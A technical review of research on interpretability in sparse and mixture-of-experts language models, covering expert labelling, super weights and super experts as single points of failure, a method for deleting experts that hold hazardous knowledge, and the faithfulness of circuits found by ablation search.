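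Filtering can also unbalance the test data. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Choosing the best expert would then favour experts with such lopsided samples. Each expert also has fewer tokens for testing. An expert that receives an eighth of the tokens would have about 156, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer, so its score would be noisier and the best-of-many effect larger.

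Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as "an initial coarse filter", and say they mean to compare the best each architecture can do. They describe no control for the filtering or for the number of experts searched. The OLMo comparison matches total size but has the same two problems. There may well be a real difference between experts and dense layers, but its size is very uncertain.

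### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single part with a describable job. For each one, they collected the passages where its output changed the model's running state most, and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model used the description to tell 10 of the expert's strongest passages from 10 passages on which other experts were active. For most descriptions, the F1 score on this test was above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes terms from role-playing games. They conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, rather than covering broad subjects or simply detecting particular tokens.

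To check the labels, the researchers wrote prompts that should trigger a particular expert and measured how much it contributed to the expected word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this mostly shows that the router selected it. Random selection would pick it one time in eight, so the labels do predict routing on prompts written to match them. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases, which is no better than the 87.5% expected by chance. The researchers didn't remove any experts in this test, so it doesn't show what the model would lose without them.

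The bracket expert's label comes from the passages where the expert has the most effect, so it could describe those accurately and still miss most of what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues scored how far each expert differs from its layer's average, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With the vocabulary divided into 5,000 small groups, the bracket expert scored 0.35 for the tokens it promotes but only 0.07 for the tokens it receives. The mix of tokens it receives is therefore close to the layer's average, not mostly LaTeX.

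### One expert, many unrelated jobs

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that each expert must handle several narrow topics or patterns, because text contains far more than 128 of them and a layer in a typical model has only 8 to 128 experts. These could be related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated, which the paper calls superposed specialisation, by analogy with features that share a neuron.

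They give two reasons to expect a single expert to do unrelated jobs. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a dimension. Second, developers train routers to spread work evenly across experts, so if a training batch covers only a few topics, the router has to split each topic among many experts. The second reason seems weaker, because OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which presumably covered many topics.

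To test the idea, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning, then counted the groups each expert's features fell into. The features of an expert with a single subject would fall into 1 group, and features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but still far from covering a single subject. For example, one expert responds both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

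Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The original scores were above 0.8, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. The original test used each expert's strongest passages, half of them positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67. The new test used ordinary passages, 15% of them positive, so always answering yes would score 0.26. On OLMoE the labels scored barely above 0.26, and 19% of them scored zero because they were too narrow.

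Descriptions built from 45 features per expert did better, at 0.49 and 0.60, but they were still only a rough guide to when an expert runs. On gpt-oss-20b, the router hadn't selected the expert for more than half of the passages that such a description picked out.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Herbst and colleagues describe where an expert has the most effect, while Lasy and colleagues describe when the router selects it. An expert could have one strong effect on a few passages and many minor effects on the rest. The grouping test also compares features by meaning, whereas Herbst and colleagues claim that each expert specializes in a task. For example, closing a bracket is the same operation in a legal citation and in a line of code, even though the subjects differ. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that need similar processing.

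Their results still count against reading a mixture one expert at a time. A short label can help a researcher decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the expert does nothing else, which the researcher would need to know before removing it. Each neuron inside an expert could also respond to a single feature even though the router sends that expert unrelated inputs. Lasy and colleagues argue that the two may occur together, because features interfere only with others in the same expert, which favours grouping unrelated features.

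With many more experts, each one might do a single job. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew. But they note that one such design needs more experts than is efficient for the computing power used, and more than strong open models typically have.

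## The case that concentration creates single points of failure

If only one part of a network can do a job, disabling that part stops the network from doing it. A hardware fault could corrupt one of the part's weights, a developer could change it while editing the model for another purpose, or a compression program could round it to zero.

The damage is worst when many functions depend on the same part. Suppose a network has 100 skills, each relying on ten weights of its own and on one weight that they all share. Deleting one of the separate weights harms at most one skill, but deleting the shared weight harms all 100. Large language models do contain weights like the shared one. The weakness doesn't show while the network is intact, and a test that deletes a few weights at random is very unlikely to reveal it.

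### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a dense model with about 7 billion weights. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight set to zero, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%.

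As a control, they kept this "super weight" and deleted the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of them larger than the super weight. Perplexity rose only to 6.08. Deleting the super weight raises the loss by 5.36, compared with 0.07 for deleting the 7,000 others together.

Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. The damaged model can't write sensible text, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, where it must produce the last word of a passage, fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Yu and colleagues describe its overall performance as guessing, which is slightly too strong. On PIQA, which offers two answers to everyday physical problems, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.9%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

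"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" reports between one and six super weights in each of nine models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families. Most are in the first few layers, and all are in the matrices that write the neurons' outputs into the residual channels. Counting weights can overstate how many separate parts are involved; for example, the six in Phi-3-mini connect just two neurons to the same three channels.

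### Finding the weight

A super weight has an unusually large effect on activations. Each value a layer writes into a channel is a weighted sum of the activations of the layer's neurons. Suppose most activations are about 1 and most weights are about 0.01, so a typical neuron contributes about 0.01. A neuron with an activation of 500 and a weight of 2 contributes 1,000 and largely determines the sum.

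Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and look for a layer where one neuron's activation and one output channel both spike. The weight they are looking for connects that neuron to that channel. They then remove that weight and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. In Llama-7B, the weight connects neuron 7,003 to channel 3,968 in layer 2.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment using the original coordinates and confirmed the collapse in all five models they tried. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its ARC-Easy accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

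Subramanian and colleagues looked for super weights in five other models by magnitude alone and zeroed the two largest candidates in each, which didn't change the models' performance. Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity stayed at 12.21, even though its largest weights, at about 1.20, exceed OLMo-1B's 0.83. The researchers conclude that the effect doesn't apply to all language models.

A better reading is that magnitude is a poor way to find these weights. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had searched one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, by activation spikes and found four super weights, all attached to one neuron. With those weights removed, the model answered a simple equation with repeated nonsense, while removing random weights left its answer intact. This is a sample answer, not a benchmark score, but it suggests that Llama-3.2-1B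 has super weights that the search by magnitude missed. It is still unknown whether the other four models have them.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that training only the largest weights can do as much harm as deletion. When they trained the 100 largest-magnitude weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and froze everything else, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is about chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. They call all 100 weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B, so the result is about unusually large weights in general. Ordinary fine-tuning seems much safer, since a standard method that makes small, coordinated changes to the attention matrices raised accuracy to 66.9%.

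### Three experts out of 6,144

Mixtures of experts can have the same weakness at the scale of a whole expert. Su and colleagues record the largest number that each expert ever outputs and call it a super expert if it meets three conditions:

- The number is larger than the corresponding number for 99.5% of the model's experts.
- It is more than a tenth of the largest such number in the model.
- The expert is in one of the layers where very large activations first build up.

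Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B qualify, with peak outputs of 744, 540 and 430. The next highest peak is 63.5. The same three qualify in the base model and its fine-tuned versions, and on English, Chinese, mathematical, legal and medical text and on code.

To test their importance, Su and colleagues made the model skip these experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of random experts. Scores are average percentages over nine general tests or five reasoning tests:

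| Model | Super experts | Tests | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | general | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | general | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | general | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | reasoning | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | reasoning | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

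Choosing the random experts from the same layers as the super experts made almost no difference.

Mixtral is the clearest example of a single point of failure, because losing one expert causes the damage. The tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B removed all three super experts together, so they don't show whether losing one would be enough. The comparison with randomly chosen experts is less fair for DeepSeek-R1. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token, while a random choice would almost always pick experts that run only when the router selects them. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts, so their comparisons don't have this problem.

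The apparent damage depends heavily on the task. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on ARC-Easy fell only from 79.5% to 76.1%, but in reasoning mode its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 88.0% to 1.4%. The damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all its reasoning ability even though its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

One likely reason is that long answers give a model more chances to go wrong. If it has a 0.1% chance of derailing at each token, it gets through a ten-token answer without derailing 99% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. A developer who checked a compressed model using only perplexity or short multiple-choice questions could miss most of the damage.

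### Why a very large activation matters

Su and colleagues trace the effect to attention, through what the literature calls massive activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it builds up in four steps:

1. The router gives the super experts unusually high scores on the first token of a text. It spreads other tokens much more evenly.
2. The three experts, in consecutive early layers, each add a very large number to the same residual channel of that token, channel 940.
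3. Later layers add their outputs to the running list of numbers without erasing it, so the large number persists through nearly all of them.
4. Attention heads in those layers then give most of their attention to the first token, which becomes an "attention sink".

The sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head attends to opening quotation marks, but the text has none. Spreading its attention evenly would add an average of irrelevant values to the current token, whereas putting 95% of it on a token whose value is close to zero adds almost nothing. The massive activation helps keep that value small because the model divides a token's numbers by their overall size before each attention layer, so one enormous number shrinks all the others.

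When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the share of attention going to the first token fell by about 90% across layers. Heads that had been doing nothing presumably began adding irrelevant information at every position, which would explain why so many abilities failed together.

This account is incomplete, at least for dense models. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B cut the massive activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy rose only from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places while the other five remain far below, which looks like a copying error. Counting only those five, the recovery is about 31%. The super weight must therefore have other effects, perhaps on tokens besides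 the first.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, explain the same kind of extreme token in terms of whole layers. They approximate parts of the network with a matrix and find that an input triggers the effect when it lies along the direction the matrix amplifies most. They also find that the first token and later tokens reach extreme values in different ways. On this account, the single weight is the most visible part of a layer-wide pattern.

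### Critical without a readable concept

Yu and colleagues found extreme concentration in dense models, which weren't trained to have few connections, so it doesn't require imposed sparsity. These experiments don't show whether imposing sparsity would make concentration worse, because none of them compares a dense model with one trained to have sparse weights.

The concentration seems to come partly from the design of attention. Su and colleagues review several changes to attention that let heads output nothing without relying on a sink, such as adding a gate that can shut off a head's output. Models trained this way had much smaller outliers or none, and some performed better. If that holds generally, developers could remove this weak point without making the network less sparse or modular.

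Super weights are also unlike the parts that interpretability researchers usually hope to find. A channel that records the type of quotation mark matters because it carries information about the text. The massive activation carries almost none, because it has the same size whatever the prompt. It keeps attention working properly, and many abilities depend on that, much as a computer needs its power supply to add numbers even though the power supply does no arithmetic.

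Su and colleagues did look for a concept, by training a sparse autoencoder on the relevant layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely tied to the super weights responded strongly to the end-of-text marker. They suggest that these weights help the model stop writing, which would explain the endless repetition. But the marker could also be acting as an attention sink, in which case the features would reflect the mechanism above rather than a concept of ending.

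How important a constant activation appears also depends on the ablation method. Replacing it with its average at the same position would change almost nothing, because it already has that value, so a researcher who used averages would rate it unimportant. Replacing it with zero would severely damage the model, and a researcher who did this might rate it the most important number in the model.

The result of replacing the activation with its average shows that the activation carries little information, which matters for interpreting the model. Setting the activation to zero is closer to what a fault or a crude compression method might do, so that result matters more for fragility. A large loss after zeroing a part therefore shows that the network depends on the part, but not that the part represents anything a person could name.

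### Protecting a known weak point

A known weak point is easier to protect than an unknown one, and compression is the best example. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each number to one of a limited set of values, which take fewer bits to store. Simple methods space those values evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a group. If the numbers run from −1 to 1, dividing that range into 127 steps makes each step about 0.016. Adding a single value of 1,000 increases each step to about 7.9, so all the ordinary numbers round to the same value.

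Yu and colleagues remove the massive activation before rounding and restore it afterwards at 16-bit precision. With 8-bit rounding, this lowered Llama-7B's perplexity from 5.83 to 5.74, compared with 5.68 for the original model. SmoothQuant, a more complex method that rescales every channel and needs sample data, reached 5.71. The benefit was larger in OLMo-7B, where perplexity fell from 8.70 to 7.80, than in Mistral-7B, where it fell from 5.32 to 5.31.

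One method for compressing a model's weights clips extreme values, rounds everything to 4 bits, and then restores the super weight. This allows larger blocks of weights to be rounded together with less loss of accuracy. Two earlier compression methods also protect the super weight, though neither singles it out. One scales it up by a factor of 12 before rounding, and the other includes it in the 0.05% of weights stored at higher precision.

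Once someone has found these few weights, storing them at higher precision protects them from compression errors and takes almost no extra memory. It doesn't protect them from a hardware fault or deliberate tampering. In principle, a developer could add a backup by replacing the neuron with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight.

### Concentrating knowledge in order to remove it

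A single point of failure can even be useful to a developer who wants to be able to switch a function off. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete before releasing the model.

The idea builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, each example normally produces an update for every weight. Gradient routing blocks the updates from chosen data everywhere except in one region of the network, so that the developer can later delete that region. Jin and colleagues point out that gradient routing and two later versions require training a model from scratch, because they stop knowledge from the chosen data from spreading as the model learns it.

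Their own method, REX, starts with a finished mixture of experts:

1. Count how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Both update the router, and extra penalties steer hazardous text towards the copies and general text away from them.
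3. Delete the copies. Then apply a light round of an existing unlearning method, which disrupts how the remaining experts process hazardous text.

They tested the result on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biological knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. The paper's abstract gives the MMLU change as less than 3 points because it compares the cleaned model with and without the copies put back, not with the original model. Across the three models they tested, more than half of the MMLU loss was in biology and health subjects, so some of the lost knowledge was legitimate but close to the hazardous kind.

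It is less clear how fully the copies hold the hazardous knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts left it at 78.9%. The copies therefore matter more than an arbitrary set of experts. But the clean-up step then lowered the score to 29.6%, which was about 70% of the total fall.

When Jin and colleagues also put the copies back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that the copies store the knowledge. They may be right, but the copies could instead give hazardous text a path around the experts that the clean-up disrupted, making knowledge stored elsewhere usable again.

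The removal held up well under further training. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score rose to 42.8% with REX, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% with the unlearning method alone. However, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the copies still in place, so that the copies would absorb any hazardous knowledge, and deleted them afterwards. The comparison therefore applies to a developer's own training before release. It doesn't show how well the removal would survive if someone else fine-tuned the public model.

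Concentration is much less welcome in a function that the developer wants to keep. In a mixture of experts, safety behaviour can depend on which experts run. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) proposes strengthening safety behaviour in the shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router selects.

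## Whether sparse models are really easier to understand

A small circuit helps explain a model only if the intact model works the same way. The usual search for circuits doesn't guarantee this, because it looks for any small set of nodes that can perform the task with all the others disabled. Such a set might use a method that the intact model never uses. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes several ways this happens.

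### Repeating the experiment on new tasks

Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse models, each with two layers, on a collection of simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights were nonzero. The first task was to continue a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". The second was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The third was to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

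The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, so the smaller circuits don't follow automatically from having fewer weights. However, the models ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million nonzero weights, and Drori presents the comparison only as a replication.

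The two experiments also disabled nodes differently. Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, while Drori set them to zero, which usually gave him much smaller circuits. He later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, although the he/she circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10. Some of the failures he found may therefore come from using zeros and may not appear in the original circuits.

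### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so a search that only revealed existing mechanisms should have failed. Instead, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the "correct" word. The real he/she task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

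That gap is somewhat reassuring, since the real task needed a smaller circuit. But a researcher who finds a 30-node circuit for a harder task can't tell from its size whether the model uses it.

The search can create a mechanism by deleting some nodes and keeping others. Suppose one node raises the score of "when" by 6 after a female name and another lowers it by 6, so the intact model shows no effect. Deleting only the second node produces a strong preference for "when" after a female name. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes for the search to choose from.

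### Nodes that change their role

In the he/she task, one attention head in the intact model attends from the last token to the name. In the isolated circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the tokens preserves information about the name's gender. Someone studying only the circuit would miss the intact model's selective attention to the name.

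Individual nodes also behaved differently in the isolated circuit than in the intact model. One separated questions from statements in the isolated circuit, but in the intact model its value at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another tracked the first person's gender only in the isolated circuit.

Drori's remaining example is weaker. A node that was positive on male names in the intact model became negative on female names in the circuit, and he says it acquired a different meaning. But its value is higher for male names than for female names in both the model and the circuit, so the change could be a constant shift on all names that preserves the distinction.

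The circuits failed most clearly on prompts that the search hadn't used. In the two-person task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first person's gender, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. He ran the search 100 times on one sparse model and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. On prompts with two people of the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, while the intact model was right 81% of the time.

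Drori infers that the intact model must use the first person's gender. That is probably true of its main mechanism, but the model could also have a weaker one based on the second person's gender. This second mechanism would help on opposite-gender prompts and hurt on same-gender ones, which fits the model's scores of 89% on the former and 81% on the latter. The search might then have found a real part of the model that the rest normally outweighs. Even so, the circuit it found would badly mislead a reader about how the model reaches its answers.

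### How normalisation helps a small circuit cheat

Layer normalisation divides a token's running list of numbers by their overall size, which can make a few nodes appear to have as much effect as many. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 towards the right answer, for a total of 5, and the list has an overall size of 10. After division, the signal is 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of the nodes adds 1, but if deleting everything else shrinks the overall size to 2, the signal after division is still 0.5.

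Drori found that the numbers entering the final normalisation were indeed smaller in the isolated circuits. To prevent this from inflating the signal, he made the circuits divide by the sizes recorded from the intact model. In the example, the two nodes would then give a signal of only 0.1. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach any given loss.

Fixing the divisor didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels but worsened those from a model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising. He suggests that one model may have had luckier settings, since he tuned the search once for each model and reused those settings in all 100 runs.

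Drori limits his criticism to the method for extracting circuits. He writes that his experiments "do not have much to say" about whether training with sparse weights is promising. A better search might find larger circuits in every model, and those in sparse models might still be the smallest. Drori recommends choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison with dense models.

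A suitable measure is hard to find. Drori ranked nodes by importance and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit, and every circuit he looked at scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had dense activity with no obvious meaning. He suspects that they mainly keep the model's activations in their normal range. If so, a good explanation of the task might reasonably leave them out.

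### Stricter tests of a circuit

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the stricter test that Gao and colleagues found much harder for their circuits to pass. A researcher first states which nodes matter and what each one represents. The test then replaces activations in every way this explanation allows and checks whether the model still performs the task.

Take the claim that one channel records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and that nothing else matters for closing the string:

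1. Run the model on a prompt with a double mark.
2. Replace the channel's value with its value on another randomly chosen prompt that also has a double mark. If the claim is right, the two values are interchangeable.
3. Replace the nodes that supposedly don't matter with their values on any random prompt, whichever mark it has.
4. Work backwards through the network, making the same kinds of replacement for the inputs to each important node.

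A single run can therefore combine activations from many prompts. If the loss rises, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Replacement values from real prompts also keep activations close to their usual size, which limits the normalisation trick.

Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets balances. They scored each explanation on a scale where 0% is the model's loss when the labels are shuffled and 100% is the intact model's loss. Explanations that gave the roles of three attention heads and some of the sources of their information scored 84% or 88%. A more complete explanation, which made more specific claims, scored 72%. In a second model, a simple account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, scored only 35%. Revising the account, partly to let the heads use more of the surrounding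 tokens, raised the score to 86%.

Causal scrubbing would probably expose the wrong rule in the two-person task. That rule implies that nodes carrying the first person's gender are irrelevant, so the test would replace their values with values from random prompts. If the intact model relies on those nodes, it would then often choose the wrong pronoun. But someone could also find the right nodes and wrongly describe them as carrying "the opposite of the second person's gender". Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two descriptions that always agree on the data, so it would miss this mistake unless the data included prompts where both people have the same gender.

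An incomplete explanation can also pass a scrambling test because some parts of a model suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule does apply, these parts only make the model perform worse, so scrambling them can make an explanation that ignores them look better than it should.

A reply to Drori's post suggests random ablation, which would disable a different random subset of the nodes outside the circuit in each trial. A standard search disables all of those nodes at once, so the circuit it finds can depend on deletions that happen to help with the task. With random ablation, the node that lowers "when" by 6 in the earlier example would stay active in many trials, and the nonsense circuit would fail in those.

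Adversarial ablation goes further by searching for the subset of outside nodes that raises the loss most. To pass, a circuit must work whichever outside nodes are present. An adversary that could choose a new subset for each prompt might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the proposal uses one subset for a whole batch of prompts. According to the reply, this also removes the need to fix the divisor in layer normalisation.

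Another way to test a circuit is to search for the inputs on which it differs most from its full model. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* and found that two of them failed to behave like the models they described. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments vary and reports that the same two circuits were much less faithful under a more precise method. None of the three circuits came from weight-sparse training, so unfaithful circuits aren't unique to sparse models. It is an open question whether sparse training would still produce smaller circuits if every model had to pass the same stricter test.

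### Pruning a finished model

The closest available evidence comes from pruned image classifiers, although these are made sparse after ordinary training. The earliest evidence is about single units. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether removing surplus weights would reveal a simpler network or force it to squeeze concepts together. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and retrained it from an early point in its original training.

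They then compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labelled with concepts. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the two regions' combined area. This is a lenient standard, since two 100-pixel regions would pass if they shared only ten pixels. Pruning left the number of interpretable units about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, after which the number fell along with accuracy. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable.

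*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) extends the question to whole circuits in vision transformers, which process images. A circuit here is a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image shows a particular class, such as an American alligator. The study addresses several of Drori's concerns. Zhang trains circuits to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and never lets a circuit divide by a smaller number than the intact model does. The study also compares circuits only after trimming them to reproduce their models equally well.

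Removing 70% of the weights doubled Zhang's measure of how modular the wiring was, and removing 90% nearly quadrupled it, but the circuits did not get smaller. The average circuit held 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model, or about 11,000, compared with 15.6% to 15.9% in four pruned models. Measuring circuit size by the number of weights instead would have made the pruned models' circuits look 3 to 9 times smaller, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

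A separate test suggests that these circuits contain what each class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, then restored some of the removed weights in one class's circuit. Across the 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For alligators, pruning cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring some of the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

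The comparison of circuit sizes is less certain. Pruned models are disrupted more than dense ones when random nodes are set to their average values, so their circuits may need extra nodes to keep working even if their decisions are no more complicated. When Zhang used values from other images instead of averages, one 70%-pruned model still had larger circuits than the dense model, but a 90%-pruned one showed no clear difference. Neither result suggests that pruning makes circuits smaller.

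This doesn't contradict the finding that language models trained with sparse weights have smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that a dense network has already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation. Having mostly zero weights doesn't necessarily make a compressed model easier to interpret.

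### Sparse activations and dead units

Limiting activations can also leave some units unused. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on two sets of artificial images, dSprites (simple white shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room). They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units and cut the number of units that could be active on each image from 500 to 50.

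A unit counts as dead if it is active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 images. With a fixed limit on activity, the share of dead units rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D. Penalising activity instead gave 41.7% and 90.6%. A further 100 passes through the data revived none of the dead units on dSprites and only a few on Shapes3D. The quality of the reconstructed images stayed stable throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the dead units.

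Specialised units also became rarer. On Shapes3D, the number that carried more than 0.5 units of information about a single property, such as the colour of the floor, fell from 905 to 328. The dSprites figures are unreliable because the paper's tables disagree, giving 1,188 specialised units at the final limit in one place and 328 in another.

Roy and colleagues conclude that the collapse is intrinsic to sparsification, but their measure of specialisation inherently penalises units that fire rarely. A unit that fires on 1% of images can convey at most about 0.08 bits by being on or off, even if it detects a rare property perfectly. At the final limit, the average unit fires on only 0.6% of images, so some units could have become more selective and still stopped counting as specialised. Their strongest method for reviving dead units also started only when more than half were dead, so it may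 never have run on dSprites.

A language model with sparser activations gave nearly the opposite result. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on each token. They reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, and only 3.5% of neurons were dead at the end of training.

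To measure interpretability, they gave single neurons much the same labelling test that Herbst and colleagues gave whole experts, using ten active and ten silent passages per neuron, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy over 100 neurons was 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Most of the gain therefore came from sparse activations rather than from having more neurons.

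However, the rates of dead units aren't comparable. Korznikov and colleagues call a neuron dead only if it fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 tokens. The average neuron in their model fires on slightly fewer than 1 in 1,000, so it would count as dead under the other study's definition. Sparsity can leave neurons idle even under Korznikov and colleagues' definition. When they doubled the number of neurons and kept the limit at 8, 22.9% died.

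Their evidence on circuits is weaker than their evidence on neurons. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept the probability of the right word at 95% or more of its original value, and the median size was 12 neurons. But each circuit explains a single prompt. The search chose the circuit for its score on that prompt, with all other neurons set to zero. Drori's criticisms of such searches apply here too.

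The two studies suggest that very strict limits on activations require a good way to revive unused units, and that the surviving units can be much easier to describe. They don't reveal much about weight sparsity. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that sparse weights directly limit how many units interact, provided the units are the meaningful features. A limit on activations doesn't do this, since each active unit can still connect to everything in the next layer.

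### What a person can do with a simpler model

None of these measures tests whether people understand the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of simplicity on 3,800 people in four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula had either two inputs or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid its numbers. The formulas gave the same predictions on ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

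People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they were no more inclined to follow its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input formula, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see all eight inputs and their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, so showing the whole formula didn't help when there was too much to take in.

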